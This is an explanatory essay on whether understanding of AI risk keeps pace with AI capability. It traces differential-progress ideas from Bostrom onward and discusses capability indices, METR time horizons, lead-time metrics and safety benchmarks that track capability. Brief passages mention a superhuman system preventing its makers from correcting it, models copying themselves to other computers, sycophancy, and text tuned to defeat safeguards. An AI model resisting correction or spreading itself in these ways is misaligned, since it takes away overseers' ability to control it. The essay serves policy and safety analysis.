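# Is Understanding of AI Risk Keeping Pace with AI Capability? How the Gap Can Be Measured and Used to Decide on Deployment

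## The proposal that understanding of AI risk should outpace capability

Differential intellectual progress is the policy of prioritizing intellectual work that lowers risk over work that raises it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) proposed it in 2012, mainly with artificial intelligence in mind. They wanted research on AI safety to advance faster than research on AI capability, so that people would know how to build a safe superhuman system before anyone could build a dangerous one.

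Capability here means what an AI system can do in tests or real work. Risk understanding, which some writers call wisdom, is an institution's ability to foresee a danger from AI, assess it correctly and know what would reduce it. A company may own a model that finds security flaws in other people's software but have only a vague idea of how much damage a criminal could do with it, or which safeguard would help. If the company's models improve faster than its understanding of such questions, each release carries more unknown risk than the last.

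### What Muehlhauser and Salamon proposed

Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", appeared in Eden, Moor and colleagues' collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. A year earlier, *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) had sketched the scenario behind it, in which people may build roughly human-level AI this century and that AI may lead fairly quickly to systems far more capable than all of humanity together. The mathematician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion". The 2012 chapter argues that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. Near the end, it recommends differential intellectual progress as a way to improve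 the odds of control.

They defined it as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this meant that progress on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety should outpace progress on capability, so that safe superhuman AI is developed before "(arbitrary) superhuman AIs", which could have any goals.

That last condition matters more to the proposal than the word "outpace". It fixes the order of two events but leaves open how anyone could tell, in the years before either event, whether safety was ahead. The passage contains no unit for progress on safety and no way to compare it with progress on capability. Muehlhauser and Salamon were writing about the progress of humanity as a whole, and they gave no test by which a company or a regulator could decide whether to deploy a particular model. Both the measure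 and the test are later extensions, and the people who supply them have to make choices that the 2012 text leaves open.

### From Bostrom's technologies to Asimov's wisdom

The idea of steering the order of progress was ten years old by then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had proposed it as "differential technological development". The paper argued that a ban will probably not stop a technology with large commercial potential, because many states act independently and cannot watch one another closely. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could destroy humanity. People can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence. The paper therefore recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those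 that reduce the hazards of other technologies, such as developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear before biological weapons.

Muehlhauser and Salamon quoted Bostrom's principle but considered it too narrow. They thought a good outcome also depended on solving certain problems in decision theory (how an agent ought to choose) and value theory (what is worth wanting) before the first AI exists. Bostrom's principle did not cover this work, because a theorem about rational choice is not a technology in the usual sense. They proposed a broader principle that included his as a special case.

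Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, broadened the idea considerably in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He proposed accelerating things such as liberal-arts education, a cosmopolitan outlook and institutions that help rivals cooperate. He imagines people in the Middle Ages racing to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly along the way, but not as much as they did over the centuries that followed, so they would have made worse decisions with the same machine than people would today. The essay opens with Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". The talk of wisdom in this debate goes back to that line, and the word does not appear in Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition.

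Michael Aird, in a survey of the vocabulary for Convergence Analysis, a research group, put the definitions side by side and noticed that much of Tomasik's list is not intellectual at all. Somebody has already invented democracy, and a country that adopts it may need political effort more than new ideas. Aird therefore proposed "differential progress" for the widest category, any lasting change that bears on risk, with Muehlhauser and Salamon's concept inside it and Bostrom's inside theirs. (Bostrom had already named peace, international cooperation and democratic traditions as worthy aims outside technology, though he left them out of his principle.)

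Each broader version of the proposal captures more of what people care about but is harder to observe. Observers can track a vaccine programme by its budget and approval date, and decision theory at least by its papers. Cosmopolitanism has no unit of measurement, and the claim that society's wisdom is falling behind AI is, for now, close to untestable. Asking which risks a named institution can foresee, assess and reduce is less ambitious than Tomasik's proposal, but observers can check the answer.

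### The argument in steps

Assembled from Bostrom and from Muehlhauser and Salamon, the argument comes to roughly this:

1. Cautious people cannot reliably stop everyone else from building AI that far exceeds human ability.
2. The first such system has to be safe, because humanity may not get a second chance.
3. Making it safe takes knowledge, some of it philosophical, that capability research will not deliver by itself in time.
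4. People can tell beforehand which work lowers the risk and which raises it.
5. They can change the order in which the results arrive.
6. The safety gained is worth the benefits that people lose or wait for.

*Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, a group mostly at Oxford, is the fullest later defence of the proposal. One of the group, Anders Sandberg, also wrote a book chapter on the subject that covers the history of attempts to control technology.

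That history partly supports the claim about bans. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s could not stop the spread of code that anyone could copy. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has mostly held, and so have the bans on human reproductive cloning, which hardly anybody wanted, though none of the bans he looked at was completely effective.

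In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. He points out that people fit locks even though a lock does not stop a determined burglar. He suspects that opposition to nuclear power stopped or long delayed some types of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. The most capable AI systems take enormous teams and resources, which makes them easier to control, but Nielsen also observes that tiny teams can often outperform them a few years later. Permanently preventing a capability therefore looks out of reach, but delaying it by some years may be possible, and a policy about the order of development requires only a delay.

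This argument about AI differs from ordinary safety policy because it claims there may be no second chance. Engineers made cars safer by studying how people died in them. Bostrom lists the futility of trial and error among the features that set existential risks apart, and a superhuman system with the wrong goals would be an example if it could prevent its makers from correcting it. But the claim also depends on how fast AI improves. If AI improves in small steps, and weaker systems fail first in visible and survivable ways, people could still catch most problems even if understanding trailed capability slightly. Understanding has to be ahead only where people could not recover from the first serious failure.

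A newer version of the argument does not assume that a single system sets off an intelligence explosion alone. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that speeds up research could pack a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, including how to handle new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy. They would have little time to judge each one. This is closer to the position of a company or regulator that must rule on one model after another.

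The belief that safe AI requires solving open problems in decision theory and value theory was a distinctive view of the institute where Muehlhauser and Salamon worked. The case for putting safety research first holds without it. If safety turns out to be mostly engineering, only the list of research to protect changes. But the argument does need the weaker claim that safety knowledge won't arrive as a by-product of work on capability. Sandberg gives one reason to believe this. Fencing a machine off, as factories do with robots, rules out many of the most valuable uses of AI, so people will want systems whose motives they can trust, and designing such motives is a separate research problem.

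### When the same work is useful and dangerous

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the atomic bomb and early computers, raised the most basic objection in his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?". He thought useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. As evidence, he cited the effort to separate secret military science from open science, which succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time.

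For Bostrom's purposes, a defence that arrives five years before the attack is a success, even if everybody ends up with both. Sandbrink and colleagues' second reply is that protection need not come from splitting a dangerous technology into good and bad halves. In their summary of the paper, they distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify the risky thing itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do. Defensive technologies reduce the harm it can cause without changing it, as a vaccine does against a pathogen. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger.

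Their model case is clean energy, a substitute for fossil fuels. Solar power was uncompetitive for decades, but people paid for it anyway. Sandberg describes how the price of a solar module has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so early buyers made later modules cheaper, which attracted more buyers. In this case, a deliberate push did change which technology matured when. Its success also required a known technical core, a single number to improve (cost per unit of power) and wide agreement on what counted as success.

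Safety research on AI has few of these advantages. Sandberg warns that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. Yet he calls it "very clear" that the right approach for AI, the standard example of such a technology, is to speed up safety methods relative to capability methods. These two statements are in tension. Perhaps the goal is clear, but it is hard to tell which projects serve it. Everyone in the field can agree that a method for giving AI harmless motives should come before very powerful AI, and still disagree about whether a given project brings that method closer or just improves the product. Tomasik describes the same problem outside technical research. He writes that forecasting tournaments might help institutions react sensibly to AI, but that better forecasting would also speed up technology in general, and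 armies could use it.

### Knowing in advance what lowers risk

Bostrom's own paper shows how badly judgements about which technologies reduce risk can age. In 2002 he named superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and defences against them. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He also wonders how much these judgements depend on the danger people are discussing at the time, which has shifted from nanotechnology to AI. Bostrom also listed surveillance as risk-reducing, though many others regard it as a tool of tyranny.

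Nielsen adds five cases where informed people disagree about whether a technology is defensive: nuclear second-strike forces, missile shields, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. A missile shield may make a country readier to strike first if the country no longer fears retaliation, even though the shield sounds purely defensive. Nielsen is most bothered that people often deny the ambiguity, some because they think the technology is "obviously" protective and others because they think it is "obviously" a threat. Funders already use the category of defensive technology to decide where money goes, so classification mistakes can affect what gets funded.

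Hiram Maxim expected his machine gun to make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's book on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg describes both failures of foresight but still thinks foresight is possible under certain conditions. It is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. For example, anyone who knew how much energy a nuclear reaction releases could foresee the bomb. It is also easier when a technology improves steadily, because people can extrapolate from the misuse of earlier versions, or when it spreads slowly, because they can watch what happens. AI meets the steady improvement condition fairly well but the slow diffusion condition rather badly.

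A further difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young enough to steer, people know little about its effects, and by the time they know more, they have invested money in it and formed habits around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, treats this dilemma as a matter of degree. Societies have managed risks better where they understood the causal mechanism even though the technology was new, where they could build precaution into equipment and bureaucratic routine, and where the danger came from the research itself rather than from products already in use. For AI, this suggests acting during development, before a model reaches customers, and valuing an understanding of mechanisms more than a long record of incidents.

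Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable", and they present their approach as one lens among several. Their wording has become more cautious over time. The first version, *Differential technology development* (2022), offered a "responsible innovation principle" and claimed that it can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. A later revision called the principle a "consideration". The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), replaced Bostrom's term with a new one.

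Sandberg offers another argument in favour. When any single actor can release a dangerous technology, the most reckless actor's judgement decides whether it is released. With protective work, one willing funder can get it started even if all the others fail to see its value. This is an advantage only if the work really is protective, because one funder who wrongly believes that a capability project improves safety can get that started too. Nielsen sensibly advises regularly re-evaluating which work counts as protective and seeking independent evaluations from people with different outlooks. Anyone who follows this advice cannot classify a body of research once and keep counting it the same way for years.

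### What delay costs

Differential progress lowers risk, but Aird notes that it could easily do more harm than good if it meant slowing down a technology that is only very slightly dangerous and would greatly improve the lives of people now alive. Partly for this reason, and partly because people resent losing funding or access to knowledge, he leans tentatively towards speeding up protective work rather than obstructing other work. Sandberg agrees that speeding work up is easier to win support for, except where protective and other work draw on the same resources. In AI they often do, because researchers and computers working on safety are not available for capability work.

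Delaying AI also carries risks. If safe superintelligence could defuse the threats from engineered pandemics and other technologies, each year without it prolongs our exposure to them. Sandberg reports that some people therefore favor a "cautious but speedy" approach to AI, and notes that the argument is disputed. It holds only to the extent that the other risks are large compared with the risk from AI itself. Tomasik worries that if careful developers slow down and careless ones do not, the careful ones will be less likely to finish first, and the pause will have made things worse. This concern supports either restraint that binds all developers, which proposals for slowing development try to arrange, or more safety work without slowing anyone.

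*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that raises growth across many sectors but may turn out to be harmful, with society learning about the harm over time. The best course in the model is gradual adoption. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption, because society would lose more if the technology were already in wide use when the harm was discovered. This result depends on the assumption that society learns about the risk during the delay. If it learns nothing, waiting postpones the technology's benefits and achieves little in return.

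Tomasik raised a related problem when he asked whether economic growth improves or worsens humanity's prospects with AI. Growth brings trade, tolerance and education as well as technology, so a fast-growing world may also become wiser faster. But if AI arrives once the world economy reaches a certain size, the relevant measure is wisdom gained per unit of growth, which could fall even while wisdom gained per year rises. Tomasik suspects that slower growth is better, just as crystals that grow slowly have fewer defects, but he calls the overall effect unclear. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. If a developer's safety team learns twice as much this year as last, but its models improve three times as much, the team has learned less per unit of improvement.

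## What it would mean for understanding to be ahead

Learning per unit of improvement is only one way to compare understanding with capability. Muehlhauser and Salamon's word "outpace" fits at least four comparisons, and a company can be ahead on one and behind on another at the same moment:

- a difference in levels: how much understanding there is next to how much capability
- a difference in growth rates: which of the two is increasing faster
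- a lead time: how many months before a dangerous capability appears an institution is ready for it
- sufficiency: whether understanding meets what the capability of present models requires

### Levels and growth rates

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) writes the difference in levels at time t as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that matters, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it. If capability grows faster than control, G widens. Control is broader than risk understanding because it includes the means to intervene, but the same arithmetic applies to understanding. The paper adds that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can yet calculate G.

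Suppose that, on such measures, capability rose from 100 to 120 in one year and understanding rose from 10 to 15. Understanding fell further behind by difference, which widened from 90 to 105, but it was catching up by ratio, since capability went from 10 times understanding to 8 times. Comparing growth is also ambiguous, because capability gained more points (20 against 5) while understanding grew by a larger percentage (50% against 20%). If both kept growing at those percentages, the difference would keep widening until about the seventh year, and understanding would overtake capability in the eleventh.

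The choice of units adds to the problem. Nothing fixes the size of one unit of understanding, so someone could just as well multiply the understanding scores by ten. Understanding then goes from 100 to 150, starting the year level with capability and ending it 30 points ahead. The ratio still falls by a fifth, but it depends on where each scale puts its zero. If zero on the capability scale is set 90 points higher, capability goes from 10 to 30. It then equals the original understanding score at the start of the year and is twice that score at the end.

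In *General capability*, an essay on the scales people use for AI, Lewis (2026) compares the problem with temperature. The step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is a convention. Comparing differences requires equal steps, and comparing ratios also requires a true zero. Lewis argues that AI capability has neither. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better.

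A developer doesn't need a common unit if it compares capability only with past capability. Anthropic's safety policy does this, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). One of its thresholds applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar trigger for all developers, who would measure progress, establish the earlier trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. Crossing such a threshold is a good reason to check whether safety work has sped up as well, which the test itself does not measure.

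### When a gap is safe

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an unchanged gap may already be unsafe, and that existing safeguards may leave an adequate margin even while the gap grows. Suppose a company's model can break into hospital networks, and its staff cannot detect criminals who use it that way. If neither the model nor the staff's knowledge changes for a year, the gap stays the same, but hospitals are exposed the whole time. Now suppose the company has good safeguards and its next model is far better at proving theorems. The gap widens, but probably nobody is less safe.

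Sufficiency compares understanding with a requirement instead of with capability. For the misuse of AI, Anterola and colleagues express the requirement as expected harm, which is the number of attacks in a year times the chance that an attack succeeds times the damage a successful attack does. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year and each success does $2 million of damage. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 3% adds $40 million to the expected damage, taking it from $20 million to $60 million. The added harm also depends on how the model is released. Limiting access to vetted customers exposes the public to less of it than open access does, while publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can expose the public to more, because anyone can then remove the safeguards.

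A developer passes this test if it can show that the added harm stays below some tolerated limit. The test doesn't require measuring understanding and capability in the same unit, but somebody has to choose the limit, and the formula's inputs are hard to estimate. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues think a common minimum standard is workable, but their model's parameters are their own illustrative estimates, and the estimate they use for worldwide cybercrime damage, about $500 billion a year, has a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. On a strict reading of sufficiency, a developer then fails the test for biological weapons, because it can't show that a model stays under a limit if nobody can estimate the harm well enough to set one.

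### Lead time in months

Lead time avoids the common unit in another way, by turning both sides into dates. For a dangerous capability i, let M_i be the month in which the first model has it and R_i the month in which an institution is ready for it. The lead is then

L_i = M_i − R_i

and it is negative if the model came first. The table gives an invented example with five capabilities, counting months from an arbitrary start.

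| Dangerous capability | Institution ready (month) | First model (month) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running fraud at scale | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Copying itself to other computers | 9 | 11 | +2 |
| Exploiting unknown software flaws | 13 | 12 | −1 |
| Helping novices make pathogens | 18 | 14 | −4 |
| Automating AI research | 24 | 15 | −9 |

The median lead is −1 month, and the institution was ready in time for two of the five capabilities. The median understates the problem because the leads are getting steadily worse. The institution needs about five months to prepare for each further capability, and a new one arrives every month or two. The median also gives a late response to pathogens the same weight as a late response to fraud.

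The record can also look better than it should if it is assessed too early. In month 15, when the last of these models appears, the institution is not yet ready for the final two capabilities, so their leads are still unknown. An analyst who counts only completed cases will report a median lead of +2 and two out of three capabilities covered. That leaves out two cases that are going badly, which a fair report would include as "at least this late so far".

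The result also depends on who writes the list. If the institution drops AI research from it, on the grounds that automating it is not itself a harm, the median rises from −1 to +0.5 even though no one has learned anything. Real lists differ in this way. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' thresholds and found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy had none for cyberattacks. In an earlier version, Anthropic had named the danger but called the right threshold and safeguards unclear. It dropped the category from the new version but kept testing for it. A lead-time record based on that policy would have had no row for cyberattacks.

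The date of the first model is also open to dispute. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow, so a model can cross the first threshold without crossing the second. Companies often rely on private tests, which outsiders cannot check. The date could also be when a company first uses the model internally or when it first sells access, and these may be months apart.

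Readiness is even vaguer. Suppose the institution in the table dated its readiness from the day it finished a written plan, and testing the plan took three more months. If readiness is dated from the end of testing instead, the leads are +3, −1, −4, −7 and −12, and the institution was ready in time for one capability out of five. Lead time is still the most useful of the four meanings for judging a record, because it measures capability and readiness in the same unit. But the list, the test for each capability and the standard of readiness have to be written down before the results come in, preferably by somebody other than the institution being assessed.

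### Putting capability on a scale

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, wear out once models can answer nearly everything on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It links old and new benchmarks through the models that have taken both. The calculation assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

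score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. With α set to 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model level with it 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. Epoch then looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together.

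Epoch AI set the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A score means nothing by itself, and old scores may shift when new results come in. Lewis notes that GPT-5 first scored 2.7, before Epoch changed the scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. By November 2026, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. Models with similar overall scores can still differ in ways that matter for safety. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Dangers usually come from particular abilities, so someone worried about hacking would learn more from the separate cyber version of the index.

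METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays experts to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It gives each model six attempts at every task, fits a curve of success against human time, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours. The horizon also does not cover most office work, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

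When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues introduced the measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the horizon's growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

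The growth rate is more trustworthy than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

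Results on real work are less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from converting ECI scores to hours, since these were not METR's direct measurements. But Epoch also tried six models on its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Work that people have to check by hand may therefore take longer to automate than the charts suggest, but attacks may not, because an attacker often has a clear test of success, such as whether a break-in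 worked.

Plotted over time, ECI looks like a straight line and the time horizon like a steepening curve. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so equal steps in ECI matched equal multiples of the horizon. That rate has probably changed since. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and at the original rate GPT-6 Astra, which scores 16 points higher, would have a horizon of only about 21 hours. Lewis also doubts that the two measures confirm each other when both show progress speeding up in 2024. People design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so a change in the tests might produce the same apparent acceleration in both.

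Whether understanding keeps pace with capability depends on the scale used to measure capability. If hours were the true unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about 5 hours, to Opus 4.6, with about 12, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI put together. A safety team that learns the same amount every year would keep pace with the models if their capability were measured by ECI, but the same team would fall far behind the same models if it were measured by time horizon.

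### Why understanding has no such scale

Nobody has built a comparable scale for understanding of risk. ECI works because many models take overlapping tests whose answers can be marked, but companies and regulators take no common test. The right answer to a question such as "how much damage could criminals do with this model?" may also be unknown until criminals have done the damage. If precautions prevent the damage, the answer may never be known, because the record will look the same whether an institution understood the danger or exaggerated it.

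Substitutes exist, but each has a problem. Scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability, so a higher score may reflect a more capable model rather than better understanding. Economic models use safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of research lowers the danger, but somebody would have to measure that too.

METR's update tested models on some of the work that understanding AI risk depends on. Its researchers asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and this kind of training is harder to apply where success is hard to define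 or takes a long time to see. If training remains harder in those areas, AI will speed up capability research before it speeds up the design of good safety tests.

Some evidence points the other way. In its 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites an Anthropic experiment. Models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days proposing and testing hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. That problem had a numerical score to improve, but METR's evaluation-design task did not. AI may therefore help a good deal with the parts of safety research that already have a score, and much less with deciding what to score.

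### Foreseeing, assessing and acting

An institution is ready for a dangerous capability when it has anticipated the capability, assessed it correctly and is able to respond. In the lead-time formula, R_i is the date when the last of these three conditions is met. The conditions fail for different reasons, so a single score for understanding would hide what needs fixing.

Forecasting AI capability is difficult even for specialists with good data. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon of any model was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the record would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Weeks later METR published a rough estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*,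 Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. By November METR's figure was about a working week, near the top of her range. Policy readers may be further behind. IFP's report still gives a doubling time of about seven months, which implies roughly threefold growth in a year, whereas METR's latest rate implies tenfold. Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not establish which dangerous things a model with a 40-hour horizon can do.

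An assessment can be inconclusive even when the evidence exists. METR spent months inside Anthropic investigating how much AI was accelerating the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to put it together, so METR could not fully settle the question. A regulator who reads the public version gets METR's conclusions without most of the grounds for them.

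Acting on a risk requires authority, money and a remedy that works. Suppose the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a new model, concluded that it would let novices attack power stations, and knew which safeguard would prevent this. IFP recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. That would get the warning to the right people sooner, but a company could still release the model if nobody with authority over it took the advice. CAISI would understand the risk completely in this case, but its lead time would still be negative, and a law might fix that when more safety research would not. Anterola and colleagues likewise expect to enforce their common thresholds only once an oversight body with audit powers exists.

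A law would not be enough where defences take too long to put in place. IFP warns that in some fields, such as engineered viruses, people may be unable to develop and deploy defences before the new capability spreads. A regulator with full powers could then delay a release, but it would need to know how many months the defences require.

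## Safety benchmarks that turn out to measure capability

When developers release a model, they usually report its scores on safety benchmarks, which test for things like truthfulness, bias or willingness to help with a crime. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), named after the practice of presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined are closely tied to capability. Even if safety scores rose faster than scores in mathematics and coding, that would not necessarily show that safety was gaining on capability.

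They were looking for differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that raise a model's safety more than its other properties. This is narrower than risk understanding, which belongs to an institution rather than a model. A company can understand that its own model is dangerous. Still, a company that knows how to make models safer should be able to build safer ones, so benchmark scores are a reasonable first proxy for its understanding.

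### Separating safety from capability

Ren and colleagues used 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users. For each group they took the same steps:

1. They put the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
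2. They calculated the first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of weights for the benchmarks that spreads the models out as widely as possible along a single line.
3. They gave model i the capability score (B · PC₁)ᵢ, its position on that line.
4. They rescored each safety benchmark so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

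The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. This means that models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a single number can summarize their results with fairly little loss of information. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same tendency. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B 1.10 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B −7.56.

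Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the models. With n models and no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80% in the notation of Ren and colleagues. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

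These are some of their results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
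| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting text that an algorithm has tuned to defeat safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

In MT-Bench, an AI judge grades 80 multi-turn conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences, and people prefer competent answers. Scores had a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used in training, about the same as with capability. A developer could therefore expect a better "alignment" score just from training a larger model on more data.

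The results for other benchmarks are harder to guess. Both ANLI and GCG test whether a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail, but ANLI correlated with capability at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge track capability while tests of a model's tendencies may not, which fits the contrast between ETHICS and sycophancy. They warn against relying on even this distinction without measuring the correlation.

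Sometimes the scoring formula makes the difference. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, can be split into two terms:

E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

where c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the left-hand term measures calibration. Take a model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, and another that is right 90% of the time and always certain. The modest model is perfectly calibrated and gets 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, while the overconfident one gets 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is better. Among chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. The square root of the calibration term alone correlated at 20.1%.

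### What a correlation can settle

If a benchmark correlates strongly with capability, a rising score is no evidence of a safety lead, because the next model would probably have scored higher even without any safety work. The improvement can still be real. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a drug is better off with a model that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason.

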